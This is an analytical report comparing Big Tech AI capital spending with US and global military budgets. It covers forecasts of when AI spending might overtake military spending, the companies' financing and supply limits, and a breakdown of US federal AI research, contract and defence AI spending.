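The third claim comes from Tarek Robbiati, finance chief of the data-storage company Everpure. He said that hyperscalers would spend about $3 trillion over three years, "2 times the defense budget". This compares three years of spending with one year's budget. Three trillion dollars is also about three times the enacted US defense budget for fiscal 2026, and is twice only the $1.45 trillion that the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

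The claim is much less striking when spending and budgets are compared over equal periods. Hyperscaler spending of $1 trillion a year would roughly equal the enacted 2026 budget, or 69 per cent of the 2027 request. The 24/7 Wall St. headline names four companies, but the article explains that the $3 trillion is for hyperscalers as a whole. Everpure also has a commercial interest in the number. At the same event, it argued that the $3 trillion would not pay off without a layer of the kind of software it sells.

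### Equipment against equipment

A fairer test than any of these comparisons would set capex against only what a military spends on equipment and on developing it.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Republican members of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Of this, $285.6 billion is for buying weapons and $203 billion is for research, development and testing, a combined $488.6 billion, or about 44 per cent of the total. Pay and benefits for service members account for another $202.9 billion. Most of the remaining $400 billion or so presumably goes to operations, maintenance and intelligence.

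| Ratio to the fiscal 2027 bill | Whole bill | Procurement and research | Procurement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, all capex | 0.66 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Four companies, 75% AI share | 0.50 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

On this basis, the four companies already spend much more than the US military. Their AI spending alone about equals military procurement and research if the AI share is 65 per cent, and is about a quarter higher if the share is 85 per cent. Amazon spent $78.7 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases, while the bill provides $42 billion for shipbuilding in the whole fiscal year.

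It isn't obvious whether the comparison should include military research. Capex leaves out most researchers' pay, while a military research budget pays for a great many engineers, which is an argument for using procurement alone. But capex includes buildings, and a weapons budget does not include bases, so procurement alone leaves out something that the companies' figures contain. The ratio of 1.5 is the cautious choice.

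The bill also differs from the companies' capex in timing and status. Its amounts are what the committee proposes to let the Pentagon commit from October 2026, and payments for ships and missiles will stretch over years, whereas the capex is mostly cash paid within 2026. As a rough correction, applying the bill's 44 per cent share for procurement and research to SIPRI's $954 billion for 2025 gives about $420 billion. This raises the ratios to 1.7 for all capex and 1.3 for the AI part, because the proposed 2027 budget is larger than recent spending.

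Less detailed spending data is available for the rest of the world. France spent $21.1 billion of its $68.0 billion military budget on equipment in 2025, or 31 per cent, which fits the general rule that equipment and its research take no more than about a third. If that rule holds outside the United States and the American share is 44 per cent, the world's militaries spent at most about $1.1 trillion on equipment and research in 2025. The nine companies' capex would be about 90 per cent of that, compared with 33 per cent of total military spending. This estimate is rough, but counting only equipment and research changes the comparison more than any dispute over AI's share of capex or exchange rates.

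Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40 years, Fitzgerald reports. Warships can serve for decades, so a navy needs less new spending each year to maintain its fleet than a company needs to maintain servers of the same value. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total capex since they were founded at just over $2 trillion, about what the US military spends in two years. The companies spent roughly a quarter of their total in the first nine months of 2026.

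## Whether and when AI spending will pass military spending

In 2026 the nine companies in TrendForce's forecast are spending about a third as much as the world's armed forces spent in 2025. Their capex has roughly doubled in a year, though, while world military spending usually grows by a few per cent. If both growth rates stayed constant, AI spending would catch up after t years:

t = ln(M/A) / (ln(1+g) − ln(1+m))

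A and M are AI spending and military spending in the same year, g and m are their annual growth rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from setting A(1+g)^t equal to M(1+m)^t and solving for t. The numerator measures the size of the gap, and the denominator measures how fast it closes. If g is no larger than m, AI spending never catches up.

For the world total, A is the nine companies' $957 billion in 2026. SIPRI's $2,887 billion is for 2025, and adding a year's growth at 5 per cent gives an M of $3,031 billion. M is then 3.17 times A, so the numerator of the formula is 1.153. If capex grows by 60 per cent a year and military spending by 5 per cent, the denominator is 0.421 and t is 2.7 years.

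| Yearly growth of AI spending | Years from 2026, military +5% | First full year ahead | Years from 2026, military +7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.7 | 2029 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 2032 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 25 | 2051 | 42 |

The date when AI spending will pass military spending depends almost entirely on how fast AI spending grows. At 60 per cent growth, counting only 75 per cent of the capex as AI spending delays that date by eight months, whereas halving the growth rate to 30 per cent delays it by more than two and a half years. A forecast of the year therefore cannot be checked unless it includes a growth rate.

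Growth is also unlikely to stay constant. If capex grew by 60 per cent in 2027, 40 per cent in 2028, 20 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent a year after that, it would first exceed military spending over a full year in 2036. The path that crosses in 2029 has the same growth in 2027, so even a perfect forecast for that year would do little to narrow down the crossing date.

### What forecasters expect in 2027

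In October, TrendForce forecast that the nine companies would spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60 per cent on 2026. It had previously forecast growth of 50 per cent. *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網), attributes the change to more expensive servers, component shortages that pushed up suppliers' quotes, and some suppliers wanting payment in advance. These factors raise spending without adding machines to data centres. TrendForce expected shipments of AI servers to rise by almost 36 per cent in 2027 but their total value to rise by more than 90 per cent, so the average server would cost about 40 per cent more. In December it lowered its spending forecast slightly, to about $1.46 trillion.

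Other forecasts are lower and cover different companies. Bank of America says hyperscalers could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24, an Italian news site. *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, a Barron's article in Mint, puts analysts' estimates at more than $1 trillion across the major data-centre operators.

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and that Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". He thinks the four largest hyperscalers will probably spend a combined trillion dollars, which would be a rise of about 37 per cent.

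SpaceX is the exception. Finance.ua, relaying the Financial Times, reports that it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, about three times its total capex for 2026. Two outside estimates are lower:

- S&P Global, a credit-rating and data company, expects nearly $200 billion, according to Kiplinger's *SpaceX’s Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending*.
- Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, put the cost of SpaceX's target of 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 at $225 billion or more that year.

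The S&P figure also covers rockets and a chip factory. Kiplinger puts SpaceX's cash at $100 billion, so most of the $278 billion would have to come from future sales or new investors.

### Will five companies outspend the Pentagon?

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX may spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, "approaching" the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. It adds that several banks expect AI capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Readers could easily infer that the five companies will pass US defence spending in 2027, but the article doesn't quite claim this. The bank forecasts aren't specifically for those companies, and the defence figure is for an earlier year.

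The claim is still plausible. The five companies' spending would have to grow by 22 per cent from $828 billion to match the enacted US defence budget for fiscal 2026, and by 30 per cent to match the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027. If the four hyperscalers reach $1 trillion and SpaceX spends the nearly $200 billion that S&P expects, the total would rise 45 per cent to about $1.2 trillion. That would be well above the Senate bill but well below the administration's request.

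### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been far too cautious about AI spending. The first three forecasts in the series below come from TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026). The August figure comes from Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

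| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026, $ billion | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 520 | 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | 600 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | 710 | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | 830 | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | 887 | about 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | 957 | 106% |

ByteDance's addition to the list in May explains little of the increase, since the February and May forecasts imply 2025 totals that differ by only about $23 billion.

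These revisions would have greatly changed any predicted crossing date. With the figures TrendForce gave in October 2025, 24 per cent and $420 billion for that year, the formula predicts that AI spending will first exceed world military spending in 2037. With TrendForce's figure of 60 per cent a year later, it predicts 2029.

Wall Street analysts also underestimated spending. Barron's found that they had raised their 2027 capex estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle by an average of 183 per cent, against a typical revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Longer forecasts go out of date just as quickly. In February 2026, Dell'Oro Group's *AI Boom Drives Data Center Capex to $1.7 Trillion by 2030* (2026) predicted that worldwide data center capex would reach $1.7 trillion by 2030, but TrendForce's nine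 companies may approach that total in 2027.

This record is only a weak reason to expect more upward revisions. Part of the error came from prices, and forecasters whose estimates have been too low for the past two years may now be overcorrecting.

### The US defence budget is moving too

The White House wants nearly $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, up from nearly $1 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's budget director defends White House plan for massive boost* (2026). The request totals about $1.45 trillion, with $1.1 trillion in regular appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation. If Congress granted all of it, the four hyperscalers would have to double their capital spending in a year to match it.

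Even then, the Pentagon wouldn't have spent $1.45 trillion in 2027. Budget director Russell Vought told lawmakers that expanding weapons production takes multiyear purchase agreements, whose cost the government has to book in the first year. Agencies have also been slow to use reconciliation money. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Congress approved roughly $150 billion of it for defence in the previous budget cycle. Almost a year later, agencies had obligated only half, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

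The committee's own bill provides $1,072.7 billion. It moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation request into regular appropriations, because the committee wants steady annual funding instead of one-time payments. The bill leaves out military construction and nuclear weapons programmes, which Congress funds separately, so total defence spending under the Senate's plan would be somewhat higher.

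None of this was law in early December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that by the end of November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at fiscal 2026 levels. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and a law firm's analysis, Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), says some of them preferred another stopgap because it would leave the main decisions to the Congress that takes office in January. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, shows the two parties' spending totals still hundreds of billions of dollars apart.

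Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports President Trump's insistence that his request "cannot be cut". On 5 December Vought conceded that reconciliation would probably not work, but said the White House could still reach $1.5 trillion by "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Democratic congressman Joe Courtney predicts stopgap funding into March, with increases for some urgent defence programmes, in Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Chris Coons, the senator in line to chair the defence spending panel, expects a final total "closer to a trillion than $1.5 [trillion]", according to Defense Daily's *Coons*.

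Coons is probably right. Vought's other legislative options would need Democratic votes, and neither the stopgap nor the Senate bill is close to $1.5 trillion. It is reasonable to assume a final figure between $1.0 trillion and $1.1 trillion, though it could be higher if the war with Iran leads to emergency funding.

### Europe's rearmament

NATO members agreed in 2025 to aim for defence-related spending of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including 3.5 per cent of GDP for core defence. Germany spent $114 billion on its military in 2025, or 2.3 per cent of its GDP, so 3.5 per cent would have been about $173 billion. That is more than Meta or Microsoft expects to spend on capex in 2026, but less than Amazon or Alphabet expects to spend.

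European rearmament has less effect than its scale suggests on the date when AI spending will pass world military spending. If NATO's European members raised their spending by 14 per cent a year until 2030, the rate SIPRI reports for Europe in 2025, they would nearly double it to about $1.08 trillion. With 5 per cent growth everywhere else, world military spending would grow by about 7 per cent a year. This would delay that date by about two months if AI spending grew by 60 per cent a year. With AI spending growing by 10 per cent, the delay would be about two years if world military spending returned to 5 per cent growth after 2030. It would reach 17 years only if military growth stayed at 7 per cent for four decades.

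### Can the companies pay for it?

Of the four largest hyperscalers, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, at $18.6 billion. Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion and Meta's minus $2.1 billion, its first negative quarter since it went public in 2012. By Fitzgerald's count, the four together still had $62 billion left after capital spending over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

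S&P's credit-rating analysts forecast negative free operating cash flow at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. Microsoft's latest quarter suggests that the 2026 forecast is too pessimistic for that company. The analysts also generally assume that capex growth will slow from 2028 as revenue picks up, which is hard to reconcile with 60 per cent growth until 2029.

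Borrowing can cover the companies' cash shortfall for a while. Bank of America's forecast of $1,163 billion in capex for 2027 would leave a shortfall of about $163 billion, or 14 per cent of the capex. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, LaC News24 reports. If lenders stay willing, the shortfall alone need not keep the companies' capex from exceeding the US defence budget that year.

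*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an equity analyst's projection of a larger gap over a longer period. The analyst projected that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. If that period starts in 2026, the projection already looks low, because spending $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 would leave only about $70 billion for 2028. More capex would widen the gap unless revenue also rose.

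Investors have begun to object to AI spending. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of that spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, though they don't directly stop construction.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told worried investors, "We can fund this plan." He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon's cloud division could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Starting from the division's latest quarterly revenue of $46 billion, reaching $1 trillion a year would take annual growth of about 40 per cent for five years or 18 per cent for ten. The slower growth is much more plausible, but it would support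 much less capex in the meantime.

### Shortages of memory, chips and power

A shortage can raise capex by increasing prices, or reduce it by leaving a company without the electricity or finished buildings it needs to install servers.

So far the memory shortage has mostly pushed spending up. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise by about 270 per cent over 2026, and estimates that memory accounts for 47 per cent of cloud companies' capex that year. That share of the $887 billion forecast from the same month is about $417 billion. If memory cost on average only twice as much as before, higher prices would account for roughly $210 billion of the year's capex.

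TrendForce expects memory's share of cloud companies' capex to reach 68 per cent in 2027, which is harder to believe. If capex reaches $1.3 trillion, as TrendForce forecast in August, these companies would spend about $880 billion on memory. Gartner (2026) expects world memory revenue to exceed $1 trillion that year, so little might remain for makers of phones and personal computers and other buyers. TrendForce also expects the supply of memory for servers and AI chips, measured in bits, to grow by only 27 per cent in 2027. Companies can design systems that use less memory, but if spending grows by 60 per cent and memory supply by 27 per cent, computing would probably grow much more slowly than capex.

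Falling memory prices would reverse the effect. Capex could then stall while the companies installed more computers than ever, and a comparison with military budgets would not show the increase in computers.

Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) reports that chips and memory are the physical limits on SpaceX's expansion, and that Elon Musk has warned that world chip production isn't growing fast enough. Power is also a limit, because the largest data-centre sites each draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. SpaceX's target of 13 gigawatts would therefore need the output of about 13 reactors.

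### Weak returns and safety pauses

The companies will cut back if the data centres don't earn enough. Amazon's cloud division spent $51.1 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, more than its revenue. Its revenue grew by 39 per cent in a year and its capex by 102 per cent. Alphabet has admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links.

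Meta replies that it expects to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse models more than tenfold within a year. Dagens PS also quotes Mark Zuckerberg on possibly selling computing power to other businesses. Greater efficiency would help profits, but Meta could then need fewer servers unless demand grows just as fast.

In the Barron's article, Wharton economist Jessica Wachter plays down the risk. She argues that revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic proves people will pay for AI, and that these companies are the hyperscalers' customers. The two companies' revenue is good evidence of demand, but their payments to cloud companies are weaker evidence because some of that money comes from investors, including the hyperscalers.

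Spending could also slow for safety reasons. Fitzgerald forecasts a trillion dollars in 2027 on the condition that there is no serious "pacing" of the AI market, a reference to proposals that developers slow their work on the most capable models. Under the formula, if capex didn't grow for a year and then resumed growing at 60 per cent, it would pass world military spending about 13 months later than it otherwise would. If growth resumed at 30 per cent, the delay would be about 15 months.

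A pause in training would probably have a smaller effect than that, at least at first. The companies also use their data centres to serve existing customers, and Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments, some of which will become capex whatever happens to its next model. A long halt would have a larger effect, because investors are paying for much of this capacity in the expectation of better models.

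### Railways, telecoms and the size of the economy

Day and Bang (2026), in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*, look for precedents in the telecoms bubble of the 1990s and the American railways of the 19th century. Dollar totals are not comparable over such long periods, so investment is usually measured as a share of GDP. By commonly quoted estimates, British railway building peaked at about 7 per cent of national income in 1847, and American telecoms investment was a little over 1 per cent of GDP in 2000. Both estimates are rough and cover whole industries.

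SIPRI's figures imply that US GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025. The four hyperscalers' capex for 2026 equals about 2.4 per cent of that, although they spend some of it abroad. As a share of GDP, the AI boom is therefore already larger than the telecoms boom but much smaller than the British railway boom.

To pass world military spending in 2029, the nine companies' capex would have to reach about $3.5 trillion. Five North American companies account for nearly 90 per cent of the group's total, so their share would be about $3.1 trillion. If the US economy grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, that would be more than 8 per cent of American GDP, a larger share than railway investment reached in Britain at its peak. This is possible, because these companies earn money worldwide, but such an investment boom would have few precedents in peacetime.

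Investment fell sharply at the end of earlier booms, so AI spending could pass a military budget and then drop below it a few years later. The financial historian John Turner, quoted by Barron's, calls such an episode a "useful bubble" because railway and dot-com investors often lost money but society kept the infrastructure.

### Verdicts

Amazon is expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, more than the $190 billion SIPRI estimates Russia's military spent in 2025. Only the US and Chinese militaries spend more than Amazon. If China's military spending grows by 7 per cent a year, it will reach about $385 billion in 2027, well above the $301 billion that analysts expect Alphabet to spend and SpaceX's reported $278 billion. No company is therefore likely to pass China before 2028, and adjusting for Chinese prices would push the date back further.

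Capital expenditure (capex) by the four largest hyperscalers has passed China's military spending at market exchange rates, and will more likely than not pass US military spending in 2027. To do so, it would have to grow 38 per cent if the US defence budget stays at its fiscal 2026 level, or 47 per cent if Congress adopts the Senate's total. Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars falls just short of both thresholds, but past capex forecasts have tended to be too low, which suggests a higher figure. If only 75 per cent of capex counts as AI spending, capex would have to grow 84 per cent for AI spending to match even the fiscal 2026 budget, so 2028 or 2029 is more realistic.

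AI spending is almost certain to pass US military spending if more companies are counted. Spending by the nine companies TrendForce tracks already matches SIPRI's figure for US military spending in 2025, and TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is about a third higher than the amount in the Senate bill. But four of the nine companies are Chinese, and a US military budget of $1.45 trillion would match the 2027 forecast.

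World military spending is likely to stay above AI spending into the 2030s. To pass it in 2029, AI spending would have to grow by about 60 per cent a year for three years, but S&P expects capex growth to slow, and most of the big spenders have run out of free cash flow. At 30 per cent a year, AI spending would pass military spending in 2032. If growth fades after 2027, as it does in most investment booms, that would happen in the mid-2030s or later, and a crash could prevent it.

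## Counting US government investment in AI

The US government spends about $6 billion a year on AI by a strict count and about $38 billion by a generous one. Both figures are small compared with the roughly $730 billion that the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. No single federal account covers all of the government's AI spending, so any total has to combine research budgets, contract records, defence programmes, chip subsidies and tax rules, some of which overlap. The administration wants a huge increase in defence AI spending for fiscal 2027, but Congress has shown little sign of granting it.

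### Research

Research is the best-documented part of US government investment in AI. Federal agencies report what they spend on computing research to a coordinating programme called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD). The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Agencies report spending on dedicated AI programmes separately from AI spending within other programmes, such as robotics or data analysis.

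| AI research, $ billion | Fiscal 2024, actual | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI programmes | 2.24 | 2.36 | 1.83 |
| AI part of other programmes | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| Total | 3.91 | 4.19 | 2.82 |
| Defence department's part | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Everyone else | 3.11 | 3.34 | 2.19 |

The fiscal 2025 figure is the one to use because it reflects money Congress approved. The 2026 column shows the White House's request. The council published it in May 2026, a year after the request went to Congress, and warned that it might not match final spending. Even the "actual" figures for 2024 are budget authority, not outlays.

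The non-defence total depends heavily on what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) counts as AI. The agency reported $1.26 billion of AI research for fiscal 2025, more than a third of the total, and 77 per cent of the NIH figure was the AI part of programmes not devoted to AI. If NIH officials counted less biomedical data analysis as AI, the national figure could fall by hundreds of millions of dollars.

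Figures for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, show how far such judgements can differ. In its own budget documents, NSF put its AI funding at $636 million for fiscal 2024 and requested $655 million for 2026. The NITRD figures for NSF fall from $825 million to $517 million over the same period.

The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request broadly spares AI research from major cuts, according to Government Executive (2026). Some of the amounts are very small. For example, NIST, the federal standards institute, plans to raise the budget of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, from $11 million to $28 million.

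### The $32 billion target

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, urged the government to double non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. A bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed the same annual figure in May 2024.

The $3.3 billion in funding for fiscal 2025 is about a tenth of the target, and the 2026 request is about 7 per cent. Doubling funding every year would have brought it to $16 billion in 2025. Federal computing research of every kind, including defence, came to $11.6 billion that year, so funding would have fallen short of $16 billion even if all of it counted as AI. The defence department's request for AI data centres doesn't count towards the target, which covers non-defence research.

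The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a think tank that continues the commission's work, cites both reports in a paper on AI research. It argues that future kinds of AI will need so much energy, computing and chip technology that rich companies such as OpenAI and Google dominate the field. Federal officials say their research complements what industry funds. The boom in private spending since 2021 has weakened the case for using public money to build larger models, which companies already build. It has weakened the case less for research that companies have little reason to fund, such as public datasets and shared testing methods.

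### Energy laboratories and public computing

The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest scientific computers, reported $560 million of AI research for fiscal 2025. The NITRD total already includes this amount but leaves out most of the cost of the computers.

The department had $772 million that year for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications, and counted only $60 million of it as AI. Across all agencies, funding for this category and for research into new computing systems came to $2.4 billion, and agencies counted about $0.4 billion of that as AI. The other $2.0 billion pays for machines and software that scientists use for climate models, nuclear physics and other research. Many of these machines can also train AI models, so a generous count could include the whole amount.

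### What the contracts add up to

Research budgets leave out most of the AI that agencies buy. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) looked for these purchases in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* by searching federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026, under which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, almost 99 per cent of it at the defence department.

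The $7.2 billion covers about two and a half years, so the annual figure is about $2.9 billion. Obligations were 966 per cent higher than in the previous batch of contracts, but that batch covered only 20 months, so obligations per month rose about sevenfold rather than nearly elevenfold. The earlier data may also contain an error, as the article reports 657 defence department contracts in 2024 but only 489 contracts in the whole batch.

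The potential value of $91.8 billion is a ceiling, which agencies would reach only if they placed every order and used every extension the contracts allow. The amount committed at first can be much smaller. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototype AI tools for military and administrative use. According to the announcement, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at the time of the award, or 1 per cent of the ceiling.

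Contract ceilings are still sometimes reported as spending. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a later article from Brookings, which published the contract count, attributes $90 billion of "AI contract spending" to the defence department. It also says that obligations had grown from $355 million, but that figure was the potential value of the first batch of contracts.

Keyword searches can overcount in other ways. If an agency renews an old data-analysis contract and adds "AI" to the description, the search counts the contract's full value, even though the work may hardly have changed. The same happens when AI is one small task in a large technology contract. Searches can also pick up unrelated contracts because health agencies use "AI" as an abbreviation for American Indian.

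But the search probably misses more than it wrongly includes. It leaves out contracts described as "machine learning" or only by a programme's name, and AI software bought as part of an aircraft or ship. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, by the market-research firm Deltek, reports $5.6 billion of AI contract obligations over three years, or about $1.9 billion a year. The Brookings search for January 2022 to September 2023 found $675 million, or about $0.4 billion a year. The two periods differ, but that is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold difference in annual spending.

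Missing data also lowers the spending total. In Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, 159 of the 663 contracts had no dollar value.

No public count can include classified spending. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, both take part in NITRD, but neither has its own line in the budget tables, and the notes on the defence total do not list them among the bodies it covers. Outsiders can't tell whether the uncounted spending amounts to millions of dollars or billions.

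### The $13.4 billion defence line

Reports on defence AI often quote a figure of $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026. The figure comes from the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, in which a reporter asked for the total request for AI. The official replied with the total for "autonomy and autonomous systems" and gave no figure for AI.

Most of the $13.4 billion was for vehicles:

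- Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, $9.4 billion
- Vessels on the water, $1.7 billion
- Ground vehicles, $0.2 billion
- Software and other technology that helps the systems work together, $1.2 billion

Underwater systems make up most of the rest. The transcript gives them "$7.34 million", which is probably a mistake for $734 million, since the smaller number would leave the list almost $0.9 billion short of the total. Software is about 9 per cent of a figure that many readers would take for an AI budget. Some of the aircraft may contain little AI, because a person can fly a drone by remote control. However, the line excludes AI for intelligence analysis or office work.

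The $13.4 billion was also a request. Congress approved some money for similar purposes in the reconciliation law of July 2025. Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026* puts the law's funding for low-cost weapons at $15 billion. That figure includes $4.9 billion for the industrial base, as well as money for the department's technology offices, and only an unspecified part of it is for AI.

### What the 2027 request would buy

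For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $102.5 billion through reconciliation for "next generation technology and autonomy" at the defence department, which it now calls the Department of War. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives enough detail to separate most of the AI spending from the drone spending.

| Reconciliation request, fiscal 2027 | $ billion | Main purpose |
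|---|---|---|
| "Sovereign" AI infrastructure | 46.0 | AI computing |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets drones work together |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI "pace setting" projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence and maintenance |
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | Drones |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites |
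| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

The first four rows, which cover AI, total $53.4 billion, about half of the request. The last four, which are mostly hardware and support, total $49.1 billion. Collaborative autonomy, the software that would make drones act as a group, accounts for only 8 per cent of the $53.6 billion drone programme, and the last four rows make up the rest.

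Budget categories can hide this difference. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that runs the drone programme, is formally for research and development, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). A general explained that the department can buy equipment with research money, though usually not large numbers of one item. Counting the request as AI research would therefore include drones, shipping containers and leased land.

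The $46 billion for AI infrastructure is much closer to what hyperscalers buy. The department wants to replace scattered clusters of graphics processors with a shared system of regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, plus portable units for forces in the field. The department would own most of this system, but some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run. The total is less than Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

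Smaller figures for the same project can look like additional programmes. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a single procurement line. Both are almost certainly parts of the $46 billion, so adding all three to get nearly $80 billion would count some of the money twice. MeriTalk reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, which includes the $46 billion.

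The request would raise DAWG's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, or about 240-fold, with $1 billion from regular appropriations and the rest from reconciliation. But a Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" the department's unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and upkeep. The 240-fold increase therefore comes from comparing one small office's old budget with that of a programme spanning the whole department.

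A better comparison starts from the $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026. In addition to DAWG's $53.6 billion request, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as the MQ-25 refuelling aircraft. Together these make about $75 billion, the total in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Spending would rise between five- and sixfold, but this probably overstates the increase, because the new total includes defences against drones and DAWG's request covers several years.

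### What Congress would fund instead

Officials put both the drone programme and the AI infrastructure in the reconciliation request because reconciliation gave them more time to spend the money. Comptroller Jules Hurst told MeriTalk that if Congress refused, the department would work out a new strategy with the White House and Congress. A new strategy looks increasingly necessary, since budget director Russell Vought has conceded that reconciliation will probably not work.

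The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an added $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for a task force on hostile drones. If the bill also funds DAWG's regular request of $1 billion in full, the group's programmes would receive about $4 billion, which is 7 per cent of the total request but about 18 times the 2026 budget. The committee spread the added money across the armed services.

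There is no sign of a similar rescue for the AI infrastructure. MeriTalk lists Golden Dome missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, but not government-owned data centres, among the priorities that the Senate bill would fund through annual appropriations.

House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills. They objected to the method of funding, which gives little indication of how much AI spending they would support.

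A second Senate bill, from the Armed Services Committee, would authorise an increase of more than $1 billion for unmanned vessels. Authorisation only permits a programme, so appropriators would still have to provide the money.

### Chip subsidies, equity stakes and loans

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize chip manufacturing in the United States. Spread over the five fiscal years from 2022 to 2026, that is $7.8 billion a year. Much of it supports chips for cars, phones and weapons, so only a generous count of AI spending would include all of it.

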